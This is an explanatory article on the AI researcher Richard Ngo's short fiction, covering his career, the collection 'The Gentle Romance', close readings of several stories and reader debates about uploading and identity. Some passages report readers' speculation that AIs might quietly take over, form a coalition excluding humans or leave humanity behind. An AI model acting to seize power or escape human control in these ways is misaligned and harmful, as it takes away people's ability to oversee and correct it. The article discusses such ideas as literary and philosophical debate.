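# Richard Ngo's fiction as a way of exploring AI futures

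## Who is Richard Ngo, and why does he write fiction about AI?

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and science fiction writer. He has worked at two of the leading AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, and much of his work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can. Since mid-2023 he has also published short stories about futures with such AI. Encour Press published twenty-two of them in December 2025 as *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*.

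People who reason about the future of advanced AI mostly use arguments, models and probabilities, but a few also write stories. Ngo has done a good deal of both, and his stories return to subjects from his essays and interviews. This makes his work a convenient case for studying what a story can add to an argument.

### Career

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then took a master's in computer science at Cambridge, and has moved back and forth between the two subjects since. The Org's career profile, *Richard Ngo*, lists him as a research engineer at DeepMind from October 2018 to September 2020. He worked there with Jan Leike on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Ngo recalled in 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that the first such experiments used simulated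 robots hopping around or finding their way through mazes, and that DeepMind did very little work on language at the time.

Ngo left DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI, and spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, which by his account was barely a field. He wanted to know what people mean by AGI, and the basis for the arguments that it could lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. At DeepMind he had found everyone more confused about these questions than he expected. By March 2022, when he appeared on the AI safety research podcast AXRP in the episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he had written a long report on those arguments and designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on AI safety.

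OpenAI hired Ngo in September 2021. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a futurist in the company, contacted him on Facebook and afterwards met with him regularly. Ngo worked on forecasting in the governance team. He told Hsu that the role was odd, with a lot of intellectual freedom and little of the usual pressure to produce a particular kind of research. He began publishing fiction while at OpenAI, more than a year before he left.

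Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his message to colleagues, in which he wrote that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. DatacenterDynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* reports that, in the same message, he said the "making AGI" half of the company's mission to make AGI go well seemed well on track. He added that contributing to the "go well" half had turned out to be much harder than he and others had thought.

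These accounts agree on the dates. Another podcast, The Metagame's *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*, says he spent three years as a futurist at OpenAI, which fits. Only Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, the page for the 2026 interview, is imprecise, since it still says he resigned "recently".

Since then Ngo has worked independently, and he hopes to continue indefinitely. He describes his research as agent foundations, a small branch of AI safety that looks for the theoretical principles behind intelligent behaviour. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Richard Ngo* that he is particularly interested in how subagents combine into larger agents, and how the larger agents then change what their subagents value. Ngo proposes that an intelligent agent is best modelled as a coalition of parts with different goals, an idea he calls coalitional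 agency.

### The stories

Ngo publishes his stories in Narrative Ark, a free newsletter with the motto "Stories of the future". Many also appear on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He publishes most of his essays on a separate site, Mind the Future.

In *Stories*, his introduction to the fiction on LessWrong, Ngo sorts it into three categories and recommends a story to start with in each. The traditional short stories deal mostly with the human side of the future, and he recommends "The Witness", about a man who wakes up in the future again and again. The vignettes and fables, where he suggests "The Ants and the Grasshopper", explore an idea more directly, with less plot and character. He calls the last category "AI autofiction". Autofiction usually means a novel about a fictionalised version of the author's own life, but Ngo uses the word for stories told from the point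 of view of future AIs. He warns that these tend to assume more technical knowledge, and suggests starting with "Succession". Simply Thought's *The Gentle Romance Book Review* describes it as the story of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, colonising a distant galaxy. The review also mentions "Tinker", in which a near-future AI develops computer chips out of proteins and carbon nanotubes.

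Ngo has also posted some poems on Narrative Ark that don't fit the scheme, including one built out of the "epistemic status" notes that LessWrong writers put at the top of a post to tell readers how sure they are of it. In a LessWrong post titled *The King and the Golem*, Writer (2024) announced an animated version of Ngo's fable of the same name by the video channel Rational Animations, which kept almost all of the original text.

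Asimov Press first published the book's title story. It follows a man from his first AI assistant until he merges with others into a hivemind, a group of minds linked so closely that they think and decide together. Ngo called it the story he had put the most time and effort into, according to the archive listing in Reletter's *Narrative Ark*.

He announced the collection on 10 November 2025. Ngo (2025), in *Book Announcement*, told readers that most of the twenty-two stories were revised versions of the best ones he had posted online. NetGalley's *The Gentle Romance* (2025), the listing for advance reviewers, gives 12 December as the publication date and 224 pages as the length. Three stories were new:

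- "Lentando" takes place in a future modelled on Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. Its heroine, Liza, is a consultant whose copies face deletion soon after they do their work.
- "The Biggest Short" concerns two traders who make a fortune buying and selling reputations while trying to keep their own.
- "Kuhn's Ladder" is about a simulated utopia with glitches that somebody seems to have designed to stay hidden.

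In the announcement, Ngo also said that he had "a few more stories in the pipeline", one of them his most ambitious so far, and that he would post them when they were done. By late May 2026 he had posted none of them on Narrative Ark, where the announcement was still the newest post. His last story before the book, "Trojan Sky", came out eight months before he announced the book.

### His reasons for writing fiction

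Ngo gives his main reason in one sentence of *Stories*, where he says fiction is valuable for exploring possible futures because "it forces concreteness", both about the future itself and about how people or AIs would experience it. He does not elaborate, and he does not claim there that the stories predict anything.

Hardly anyone would object to the claim that people will gradually come to live with AI assistants, because it fits almost any course of events. Eager customers might turn on every feature on the first day, or employers might require their staff to use them. The opening of Ngo's story *The Gentle Romance* is more specific. A man wears augmented reality glasses, which lay computer images over what the wearer sees, for several months without turning on the AI assistant inside them. He likes the glasses because they feel cosier and more secluded than a monitor, but he is put off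 by the idea that the assistant would see whatever he sees and form opinions of him, much as other people would.

To write those few sentences, Ngo had to decide several things that the general claim leaves open. The man gets the hardware before he gets the AI. He is free to refuse the AI, and he can hold out for months. Something like embarrassment holds him back, where a forecaster might have assumed it would be price or doubt about whether the AI works. Any of these details could be wrong, but readers can work out what follows from them. If embarrassment is the obstacle, making the assistant cleverer won't remove it and could well make it worse, whereas an assistant that seemed not to judge might win him over quickly.

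Commitments of this kind also give readers something specific to question. Later in the story, AIs overtake the man at programming, and he spends most of his workday talking to users about the problems they want solved. One reader asked online why he would still have that job when the AIs in the story understand people so well. It's a good question, and someone who had written only that AI will transform programming wouldn't have had to answer it.

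Copies make the other half of Ngo's sentence, about experience, easier to see. In the 2022 AXRP interview, he pointed out that a trained AI model is very cheap to copy, so whoever builds one AGI will probably end up with a great many, and researchers will have to reason about how they interact. Readers can follow this argument about numbers and incentives without imagining a copy's point of view. "Lentando" puts a named character in roughly the position of one of those copies, though Ngo doesn't draw the connection. When a copy is a character who will soon be deleted, the author has to decide whether she knows it, whether she minds, and what she does with the time she has left.

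Asked in the Manifold interview what the future looks like, Ngo described layers, with strange things happening far out in space, Earth as more of a preserve for normality, and places on Earth where people carry on much as the Amish do now. He is most interested in where the layers meet, for instance in how a much more capable part of the world could remain decent towards groups of much less capable agents. He said that in many of the book's stories, especially those in which things go well, he tries to extrapolate legal systems, economic systems and people's relationships into settings like that. He was less specific about the stories in which things go badly, but mentioned a post-apocalyptic one that was his attempt at the closest physically plausible thing to zombies.

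He also named a theme, and this is the most direct link he has drawn between the fiction and the research. The question of identity, he told Hsu's team, runs through the book and through his research as well: "I literally think we don't know on a technical level" what an identity is. In *Book Announcement* he had put it less technically, as the struggle to hold on to who we are through radical technological change. The problem is not confined to stories. Earlier in the same interview he complained that "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, is badly defined, and one of his examples was uploading, the moving or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Suppose doom means that everyone dies. Some people think an uploaded person has died and others don't, so the same future may or may not count as doom, and no amount of forecasting skill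 will settle which. (Ngo's own preference is to avoid the choice. He would not step into a teleporter that destroyed the original, he said, and would wait for one that didn't.)

Another remark from the interview bears on the fiction only by inference. Ngo was explaining his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for longer than almost anyone that AGI is likely to kill everyone. As a Bayesian, Yudkowsky assigns each hypothesis a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Ngo objected that "all the hard work is in thinking of the hypothesis in the first place", and suspected that Yudkowsky reasons too much as if he already had all the hypotheses.

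The standard formula shows why this matters. A Bayesian who sees evidence $E$ revises the credence in hypothesis $H$ by the rule

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If nobody has thought of a hypothesis $H$, there is no probability $P(H)$ to revise, and the evidence only shifts credence among the hypotheses already on the list. Reserving some credence for "something else" doesn't help much, because updating it requires $P(E \mid H)$, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and "something else" is too vague to determine that probability.

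Ngo's description of his vignettes suggests that he often starts with an idea and uses the story to explore it. Writing stories may also help him come up with hypotheses, since anyone who has to fill a future with laws, jobs and marriages will probably stumble on possibilities that a forecaster with a list of outcomes would miss. But he did not say that he writes for this reason. The remark that might suggest it was about Yudkowsky's way of reasoning.

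Ngo also complained on Manifold that researchers who publish papers can't really start from vague concepts and gradually make them precise. They need a clean formalism from the outset, even if it is the wrong one. He didn't mention fiction here either, but the author of a story can leave "identity" undefined as long as he can say exactly what happens to Liza's copies. That seems a useful discipline for someone who thinks the central concepts of his field are still too vague to formalise, and it may be part of why Ngo, a theorist of agency, took up short stories.

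Ngo is less attached to the short story itself. In *Book Announcement*, he promised more stories but wrote that it was hard to say how much he would write over the next few years, because he had a sense that static text would soon stop being the best way to tell stories. He wants to work out what the "successor format to the short story" will be, but he did not describe it. The word "static" suggests a format that changes with its reader, which the animated "King and the Golem" does not do. Such a format would fit poorly with his main reason for writing fiction, because the author no longer has to settle everything in a scene if the reader can alter it.

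## What do the stories show, and how do they relate to his essays?

### "The Gentle Romance"

The hero of "The Gentle Romance" (January 2025) is a lonely programmer who plays a space colonisation game on his commute. He eventually turns on the AI in his glasses out of irritation, because every app has its own assistant and the one that helps him code can't read his email. The built-in assistant can see everything, and soon they are arguing about the future. It tells him that he will one day live in virtual worlds, and that he won't despise the primitive person he used to be. "You'll look back and love your current self," it says, and he laughs.

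From there, nearly every new technology fixes a problem that the last one exposed.

1. He learns to read the assistant's messages as abstract images, which are much faster than text. Now he takes in more than he has time to think about.
2. He finds a service that predicts what he would conclude after longer reflection. It learns from his history, and from his answers when it asks which summary would have helped an earlier version of him most. He calls the voice his meta-self and sends it to meetings with other people's meta-selves.
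3. The meta-self is still an imitation, and sometimes he senses something alien under its phrasing. He buys an ultrasound brain scanner so that it can work from his brain activity, and his separate drives acquire voices of their own.
4. A later headset tracks individual neurons, which lets him run copies of parts of his mind in the cloud. He worries that the copies fear being shut down. After weeks of hesitation he gets a neural lace, a brain implant that can write their memories back into his head.
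5. By now his biological brain is a small component of a mind that runs on hundreds of processors, and it is the slowest one. He and his wife Elena, whom he met through a book club, lie down in a hospital and let their bodies die.

A few months later the couple hold a second wedding and merge into one mind, which Ngo calls "ze". Ze raises three virtual children and joins old friends in a hivemind. When humanity decides to colonise the stars, the hivemind can't decide whether to go, so it temporarily splits into its original members. The man, now "he" again, is alone in his mind for the first time in decades and wonders how he ever bore it. He immediately knows what he will choose. Then he thinks of the cynical young man he used to be and loves him, as the assistant said he would.

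The story explores, through one man's choices, whether a person can endorse every step in a series and still end up somewhere he would have refused to go at the start. On the first page, the man shudders at the thought of an AI watching him. Later he spends weeks on the implant, while the death of his body takes up two sentences. By then so little of him depends on his brain that losing it hardly registers. Unlike with the teleporter that Ngo said he would refuse, there is no single moment when a whole person ends and a copy begins. Whether that makes the process any safer is a hard philosophical question that Ngo doesn't argue in the story.

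The happy ending is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system that predicts the man also changes him. Early on, he hears his meta-self call him an idiot, which he often calls himself, and finds it jarring. He starts recording only gentle messages. The meta-self becomes gentler in response, which makes it easier for him to be gentle too. His eventual love for his younger self may be partly a result of this. Readers disagree about whether the outcome is a utopia.

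In his credits, Ngo acknowledges Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" as a model. The story first appeared in *Analog* in April 1989, according to Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *The Gentle Seduction*. In the opening, as summarised in JumpCrisscross's *The Gentle Seduction*, a man who works with computers gets to know a woman who works with trees. Baen's page for Stiegler's collection, *The Gentle Seduction*, describes technology as the "gentle seducer" that eases people out of life on Earth and into mastery of the universe. Ngo keeps the gradual approach, but his reluctant character is the computer worker and his enthusiast is an AI.

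### Coalitional agency

Two months after the story, Ngo published the essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*. A "scale-free" theory would cover agents at many levels, from the parts of a mind to whole companies and countries. The standard theory describes an expected utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a single number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Ngo argues that this theory works badly for agents made out of other agents.

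His example is two maximisers, Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and who want to merge. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a merged maximiser that respects whatever they agree on has to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose there are $N$ cakes and Alice gets $a$ of them. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the merged agent's utility is

$$U = w_A\,a + w_B\,(N-a) = w_B N + (w_A - w_B)\,a.$$

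$U$ rises with every cake that goes to whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight, so that person gets them all. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the tiniest incentive could sway it. A maximiser has no reason to prefer tossing a coin, because a mixture of two options never has a higher expected utility than the better one. Whoever lost the toss would also be tempted to back out.

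In Ngo's alternative, the parts keep their own goals after they join, and they decide together by voting, bidding and bargaining. Alice and Bob can then build fairness into the procedure even though neither has it as a goal.

Because the essay states its premises, readers could challenge them one at a time. One commenter pointed out that if Alice's utility is linear in cake, she should gladly trade her share for a 50% chance of slightly more than double it. If each extra cake matters less to her than the last, the weighted average already gives a sensible split. (With equal weights and utilities of $\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{N-a}$, each gets half.) Ngo agreed and rewrote the passage, but replied that the approach fails as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal.

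Another commenter argued that two agents should want a merger that captures every mutual gain, and that such a merger would again produce a single maximiser. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. Spouses who divide up their decisions will sometimes work against each other, which is wasteful. They could avoid the waste by making one of them a dictator who promises to give the other's wishes proper weight, but in any realistic case the other wouldn't trust the dictator to keep the promise, so each keeps some power.

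"The Gentle Romance" avoids this objection because the two people who merge are a married couple who already trust each other. Before they merge, the protagonist and Elena can send thoughts directly into each other's minds. He is ashamed to let her see how lost he was before they met, and she is afraid he will discover how much she fears abandonment. By the second wedding they have little left to hide. But Ngo says almost nothing about how the merged mind makes decisions, which is what his theory is about.

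The inner voices fit the theory better. Ngo also credits Richard Schwartz, who developed Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which patients talk to the different parts of themselves. The hero talks to his drives to be respected, good and desired in much the same way. He comes to see that they hurt him only because "they don't understand how to work together", and they calm down once he listens.

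In the comments on the essay, Ngo raised a worse possibility, that an agent might demand more cake by saying it gets very angry without it. Even if the agent is bluffing at first, it may then find it worthwhile to become angrier for real. The hero has an angry part too, but it never discovers that it can benefit from anger. If it did, his patient attention would reward its anger, and he would need a procedure that gave his parts no reason to exaggerate.

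The theory only partly accounts for the hivemind's split. It explains why the members still have a say after decades together. But a maximiser that cared about its members' wishes could also send the adventurous ones to the stars and keep the others at home, since that would suit everybody. The difference is that a maximiser would work out what each member wants and assign places itself, whereas the hivemind lets its members decide.

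What the theory lacks is a rule for when to do that. Voting, bidding and bargaining are ways for a coalition to decide together, and the hivemind stops being a coalition because it can't. Bargaining theory does have a place for exit: the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. For a member who can leave with his own mind intact, that is easy to specify. It's much harder for one man's wish to be respected, which has nowhere else to go. (The story has a puzzle of its own here. The call goes out for people willing to fork themselves, so why can't every member send a copy and also stay at home?)

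In an earlier essay on coalitions, Ngo asked what would make agreements between parts of a mind binding without outside enforcement. His tentative answer was self-trust, because someone who breaks his past self's commitments can hardly expect his future self to keep the ones he makes now. He called these ideas speculative and referred readers who wanted "more tangible intuitions" to a short story.

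The split shows what a story can add. The hero uses his right to leave a hivemind and finds that he can hardly stand being alone. Decades of membership have changed what he wants, so a right that looks like a solid safeguard in principle no longer protects much that he values. An essayist could state this objection, but the story's reader has also watched him come to feel that way, and may even have been pleased for him.

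### "The Witness"

The narrator of "The Witness" can't meaningfully agree to anything, because the people he deals with can rewind him, whereas the hero of "The Gentle Romance" agrees to every step. The narrator, a defence lawyer, wakes up and finds a man with a police badge at the door. When he says he'll check with the station, the man snaps his fingers, and the narrator wakes up again with no memory of the visit. In the next run, he learns that he died and that people a century later have copied his frozen brain into a simulation. That run also ends, after he guesses that they have improved his mood to make him easier to persuade.

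In a longer run, he learns why his hosts want him. AIs run almost everything, but for historical reasons the legal system still depends in some ways on human judgement, and he is closer to historical humans than anyone alive. An AI tutor takes him back through property law. Then a woman named Felicity asks for his intuitions about whether taking a spare body is theft or kidnapping, if its owner has several but can only occupy one at a time. In another run the subject is contract law, and she asks whether a dead man's contracts bind his surviving copy. When he asks what comes next, she mentions that they are about 90% done, with five thousand or so to go, and he discovers that his hosts are running about fifty thousand copies of him.

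So the witness has been testifying about the rights of copies without knowing that he was one of thousands. He then lets slip that a woman in a red dress flashed into his vision and warned him not to trust his hosts. The case fails because the hosts are responsible for any tampering with their witness. In a later run, a future version of himself beats him with a baseball bat for wasting centuries of their computing budget.

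Felicity's questions would work in an essay, but an essay couldn't put the reader in the same position, because only the reader remembers all the runs. The narrator makes a reasonable decision each time based on what he knows, but the reader can see that his "yes" means little when his hosts have erased the times he balked.

Ngo doesn't mention a matching essay in the text. One commenter compared the story with an exchange between Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Yudkowsky. D'Angelo asked whether a balance of power between AIs could keep the law enforceable. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would form a coalition that excluded humans. In Ngo's story, the law survives and humans keep a role in it, which gives someone a reason to run a man fifty thousand times.

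### "The Ants and the Grasshopper"

"The Ants and the Grasshopper", which LessWrong's *Parables & Fables* dates to 4 June 2023, is one of Ngo's earliest stories. It opens with Aesop's version, in which a starving grasshopper asks some ants for food, admits that it sang all summer, and gets nothing. Ngo then retells the fable repeatedly.

In one version, the ants are sympathetic but explain that helping would create bad incentives. In the longest version, a flood has washed away the grasshopper's food, and the ants feed it. Hundreds of other animals hear about this and soon arrive with tragic stories, some of them false, so the ants start vetting claims. Other animals pool their food in large storehouses that can handle the paperwork. When several storehouses fail in one year, the ants bring in regulations and taxes. Eventually they are so busy running the system that they stop producing food.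 The next fragment begins "And therefore", revealing that this history was the ants' argument for refusing the grasshopper, and that a reader who agreed with it has sided with them. The ants go back to work, pleased to have such defensible reasons.

One ant then slips over to the grasshopper and offers to bring it food at dusk: "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation." Ngo had once moved this line much earlier. A reader objected that it meant most after the bureaucracy, as a sign that individuals can still choose to do something kind, and Ngo moved it back after thinking about it on and off for several years. The line's position changes its meaning, whereas the order of an argument's premises doesn't affect whether its conclusion follows.

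The final versions take place in space. The grasshopper is the last remnant of the humans who spent their resources on laughter and love, and the ants are machines racing to seize galaxies for a purpose they no longer know. The grasshopper offers them a trade based on timeless decision theory, under which an agent can have reason to keep a bargain even when the other side can no longer punish it. The ants take the grasshopper's energy and extract useful shortcuts from its mind. In return, they store the mind to run it again when the expansion is over.

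Ngo credits Aesop, Kierkegaard and the economist Robin Hanson, among others, as influences on the fable, but none of his own essays. Nearly two years later, though, in the comments on the scale-free essay, he suggested that powerful agents might keep devoting some of their resources to the values of their weaker ancestors, which would give the generations less reason to fight. He called this "the generational contract" and offered it as grounds for optimism. The fable has a similar bargain, but a bleak one, because the grasshopper must then wait in storage for a summer that is aeons away.

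### "Succession"

The self-replicating probe that narrates "Succession" is on the ants' side, and takes a solar system apart to launch more probes. It travels at 99.99% of the speed of light in jumps of about 50 million light-years, and weighs a few hundred kilograms once its fuel is gone. Slowing down on arrival requires half a billion kilograms of antimatter for each kilogram of probe. Collisions with dust and debris destroy over 99% of the probes. A surviving probe needs several years to build its first copy, and it takes half a century to make enough copies to start proper industry.

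The antimatter figure is easy to check. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send probes to other galaxies. Rearranged, their rocket equation is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\Delta v/c)}{u}\right),$$

where $m_0$ is the mass before braking, $m_1$ the mass afterwards, $\Delta v/c$ the speed to lose as a fraction of the speed of light, and $u$ a measure of engine performance. For an antimatter rocket they use $u = 0.567$. Stopping from 99.99% of light speed then gives $\exp(4.95/0.567)$, or about 6,200 kilograms at the start for each kilogram that arrives. Ngo's figure comes to about a billion, since half a billion kilograms of antimatter need the same mass of ordinary matter to react with. That implies $u \approx 0.24$, so the probe's "incredibly efficient" engines are less than half as good as ones that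 Armstrong and Sandberg consider middling. The discrepancy at least makes the expansion look harder than it need be.

It does affect the probe's choice of speed, though, which the probe says it weighed "with infinite care". The probe reckons that flying slower by 0.01% of light speed would halve the energy it needs but delay it by millennia. The delay is right, at about 5,000 years over 50 million light-years. But with the engine that the fuel figure implies, the fuel load would fall to about a quarter and each kilogram would take about 30% less energy to launch, so the total energy would fall to roughly a sixth.

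Readers found other problems. One pointed out that a slingshot around a stationary black hole can't slow a probe down relative to that black hole, so Ngo changed the wording to a powered flyby, in which the probe fires its engines as it passes. Another asked why the probe has to build a giant telescope to download its software when a gram of DNA could store it all. Ngo conceded that this was probably a mistake, but the plot needed the telescope to detect aliens. A third reader suggested that the probe could use the telescope to receive strategies that its makers discovered after launch, and Ngo adopted that as the official explanation.

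The aliens come from the opposite direction with much the same technology. To prepare for them, the probe installs an upgrade and feels its motivations rearrange around a new goal. It reports this calmly, and goes on saying "I" through every copy and upgrade. It builds the computers for the negotiations from the aliens' blueprints, so that the aliens can check for sabotage, and gives them exactly half. The two sides trade knowledge and look for small changes that would bring their values closer together. In time the probe is too simple to contribute, so it acquires a personality and becomes a celebrity who tells the story of first contact.

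Ngo notes that "Succession" drew partly on his research modelling far-future expansion strategies, not on an essay. The story also relates to the scale-free essay, though he doesn't draw the link. A commenter on that essay proposed that AIs could prove their honesty by letting the other side watch them being rebuilt to a known design. Ngo had already used a similar idea in the story, with the jointly checked computers, but he was sceptical of the proposal. He replied that it works if an agent's goals are written out explicitly, but fails if the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret. The civilisations in the story don't have this problem because each can deduce the other's values from its evolutionary history and some sample genomes and brain maps, an assumption Ngo would have had to defend in an essay.

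## How have readers and reviewers judged the stories?

"The Gentle Romance" was popular on LessWrong, where Ngo posted it on 19 January 2025. It has 242 points and 46 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, while six other posts from the same day have between −5 and 90 points. The moderators also curated it, which means they picked it out as worth everyone's attention. The moderator who wrote the notice called the story one of the best descriptions of the good futures people should "maybe expect if things go well".

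Several readers in the same thread saw the story as horror. In their view, a lonely man gradually hands his judgement over to software until he has nothing left to do but die. One of them found the story both dystopian and implausibly optimistic, which made it more depressing. Opinion was similarly split on Asimov Press's site, where one reader called the story "absolutely stunning" and another "pretty horrific". A third liked it very much until they could see a happy ending coming, and then missed the tension.

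### Whether the man survives

One critic granted that the uploaded couple might be "qualitatively" the same as the originals, but denied that they were the same people. Philosophers also distinguish between being exactly alike and being the same thing. Two copies of a book from one print run are qualitatively identical, but they are still two books. On the critic's view, even a perfect upload is only a very good replacement for the person who died.

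A defender answered that people who slowly augment themselves with AI tools remain themselves, even when the pattern that makes them up starts to run on silicon. This reader saw nothing even plausibly wrong with the early stages and thought the later ones seemed acceptable too, partly because the man integrates his copies' memories into one central mind.

Another critic brought up the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. This reader argued that if you take a boat apart and build a house with the pieces, you no longer have a ship at all, so what the parts end up forming matters, as well as whether the change is gradual.

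This is a better objection to Ngo's story because it should worry even people who think only the pattern matters. In the usual thought experiment about gradual uploading, neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job, so the pattern never changes. Ngo's hero keeps his brain and adds to it until it is a small part of something much larger, and then gives up the brain. Most of the pattern that leaves the hospital is new. A defender could reply that most of an adult's mind is also new compared with the child's, and nobody calls growing up a death. But some of the hero's additions come from outside him. His meta-self begins as an AI's imitation of him, and he follows its advice for years before copies of his own mind take over its job.

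Two other readers argued about whether there is any point at which someone who uses tools stops being fully human. One put it where people start to rely on machines that do the same kind of thinking as they do, so that an abacus is harmless but a chatbot isn't. The other turned the disagreement into two graphs of lost humanity against time. On the first reader's view the graph is $\max(0, x)$, which is flat until language models arrive at $x = 0$ and rises from there. The second reader preferred $e^x$. Since

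$$e^{x+a} = e^a\,e^x,$$

choosing a different starting date only rescales the curve. It has no corner where the trouble begins, and the invention of books looks much like the invention of chatbots. This is neat, but it assumes that books and brain implants belong on the same scale, which is what the first reader denied.

Even if readers agreed about identity, part of the dispute would remain. The hero starts asking the AI for help long before he uploads anything, and one reader complained that he becomes a puppet who will gradually lose the ability to have his own thoughts. The same reader was reminded of Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring", in which a magical earring gives its wearers uncannily good advice while their brains waste away. The essay *Contra the Usual Interpretation of the Whispering Earring* defends the earring, arguing that if the wearer goes on living a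 coherent human life with a vestigial brain, something must be doing the thinking, so the earring is closer to an upload than to a demon that possesses people. This shows where the thinking happens, but it doesn't establish that the thoughts are still the wearer's, because a sufficiently good impersonator could also lead a coherent life.

The complaint about loneliness is weaker. One critic wrote that the man has no community, only technology, but he joins a book club, organises social events and marries someone he met there. His meta-self does prompt him to ask her out, though.

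The two sides also compared the story with different alternatives. The defender expected most futures to be much worse, with everyone dead and nothing humanlike left. He or she pointed out that Ngo's characters at least get time to reflect before each step, that no boss threatens to fire them for refusing an upgrade, and that even if they did die, their successors still value many of the things people value now. The critic agreed that this beats extinction, assuming that living humans still had some power in the background. Ngo mentions billions who keep their bodies or upload as individuals, but not how much power they have. Even the moderator who praised the story thought a worse future was more likely, one where similar events hollow people out without their noticing. So readers could agree about nearly everything that happens in the story and still disagree about whether it is hopeful.

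### How the story's world stays safe

Ngo takes for granted in the story that somebody has achieved alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or would endorse. The reader who asked why the man would still have a job talking to users accepted this, but wanted to know how it was done. The reader also asked whether the law stops the AIs from taking over, and where they have gone by the end.

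The text contains partial answers. Copies of parts of the man's mind help him do his job by sifting through all the incoming information while he attends to the most novel conversations. The AIs are also still around, and after the couple merge, "zir AIs" make games and artworks on request. But this makes the question about law harder to avoid, because very capable systems still work for their owners decades later and Ngo never explains what keeps them doing it.

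A more sympathetic reader tried to infer what the story leaves out. This reader reasoned that someone greedy could use the same predictive tools as hired labour, with one person doing the work of a hundred, which would leave the hero without a job. The reader concluded that people have either solved alignment for both AI and the society that uses it, or solved it only for AI and undergone "a soft takeover that the humans don't even recognize". The second possibility is close to the critics' reading, and the text doesn't rule it out, since Ngo describes almost nothing that the hero doesn't notice. Another reader doubted the whole trajectory, and expected AIs to build their own civilisation and leave humanity behind unless something greatly slowed or constrained them.

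The reader who had asked about the job later found a tweet by someone who said they had just interviewed Ngo. According to the tweet, Ngo wasn't attached to the less realistic ideas in his stories, and didn't say that they would happen or that they should make anyone feel that the risk from AGI is no big deal. The reader concluded that the questions had no answers, and added, "Fair enough, I suppose."

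The account fits *Stories*, where Ngo doesn't claim to predict anything either. But some readers wanted to use the story as a guide, so it matters that the story starts after alignment has been solved and leaves out the hardest part of reaching such a future. One reader called for far more science fiction that "maps routes to positive futures" and thought this was a great step. Another asked whether anyone was already building the picture language that the hero learns to read. A third was working on private tools for recording keystrokes and speech as material for AI-assisted thinking, along with training meant to preserve the user's own mind.

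### Whether the trees have to strangle each other

Ngo replied to a reader who objected to one simile. As the hero and Elena learn to trust each other, their minds intertwine "like the roots of two trees". The reader had grown up among the forests of northern California and knew them as places where trees constantly kill their neighbours by taking their light and water. Oaks there have been dying of a fungus that spares the bay trees, which benefit from the loss of their competitors. So the reader wondered which of the couple "spiritually died" in the merger, and couldn't tell whether Ngo favoured it, was luring his audience into an error, or was just riffing.

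The same reader thought Ngo's "The Gentle Romance" and the story it was modeled on, Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", should swap titles. The reader saw Stiegler's story as a romance because the heroine's augmentations are small, have a clear purpose, and turn out to be gifts from a man who loved her. Ngo's story seemed more like a seduction, since algorithms coax two confused people into killing themselves.

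Ngo replied that he was a romantic who believed people could gain arbitrarily much from symbiosis if they were careful and skilful enough. He wrote that very few people are at present, and that he wanted partly to convey what it looks like when AI provides most of the skill. In his view, trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent enough to cooperate.

This answers whether he meant the romance sincerely. It also shows that, although he may not be attached to the details, he does hold the belief behind them. The bay trees are a problem for that belief, because their gain from the oaks' deaths doesn't come from a lack of skill at cooperating. Cleverer trees might find an arrangement that suited both species, or the bays might get better at spreading the fungus. Skill helps only if each side gains more from cooperating than from winning, and if whoever supplies the skill has no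 interest of its own in the result. The readers who saw a puppet were worried about the second condition.

Elsewhere in the thread, Ngo's account of writing the story complicates his claim that fiction forces concreteness, because it took a friend's repeated questions, not the short story form, to get the details out of him. He generally starts writing without a plot. The friend read the draft and left about fifty comments where he had been too abstract or vague, each of which just said "like what?" Ngo called this extremely valuable, but it nearly broke his will to finish, and he needed about a year to work through most of the comments. When someone remarked that the result was more concrete than his other stories, he answered that his brain doesn't work that way by default and that this one was probably an outlier.

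### The fables in LessWrong's annual review

Points on a new post reflect first impressions. LessWrong also runs an annual review, in which members look back at an earlier year's posts, spending a couple of weeks on nominations, a month on writing reviews and two weeks on voting. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, members nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written that year, and the top fifty go into a permanent "Best of LessWrong" collection. "The Ants and the Grasshopper" came 20th. The full ranking has two more of Ngo's stories much further down, "The Soul Key" at 91st and "The King and the Golem" at 123rd. ("The Gentle Romance" came out too late for this review or the next.)

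Voters put the fable 54 places above "Towards Monosemanticity", a well-known paper from the AI company Anthropic on finding interpretable features inside language models, so they weren't ranking by technical importance. One comment suggests what they valued. The commenter observed that people can work out in the abstract what a decision rule would do in a hard case and still be unprepared for how it feels to follow the rule. Fiction can make readers feel that gap, and the commenter thought this piece did so without heavy-handed clichés. Another reader, who helped decide which newcomers could join LessWrong, wrote at length about the grief of turning away perfectly good people, and found it disorienting not to know whether to identify with the ants or the grasshopper.

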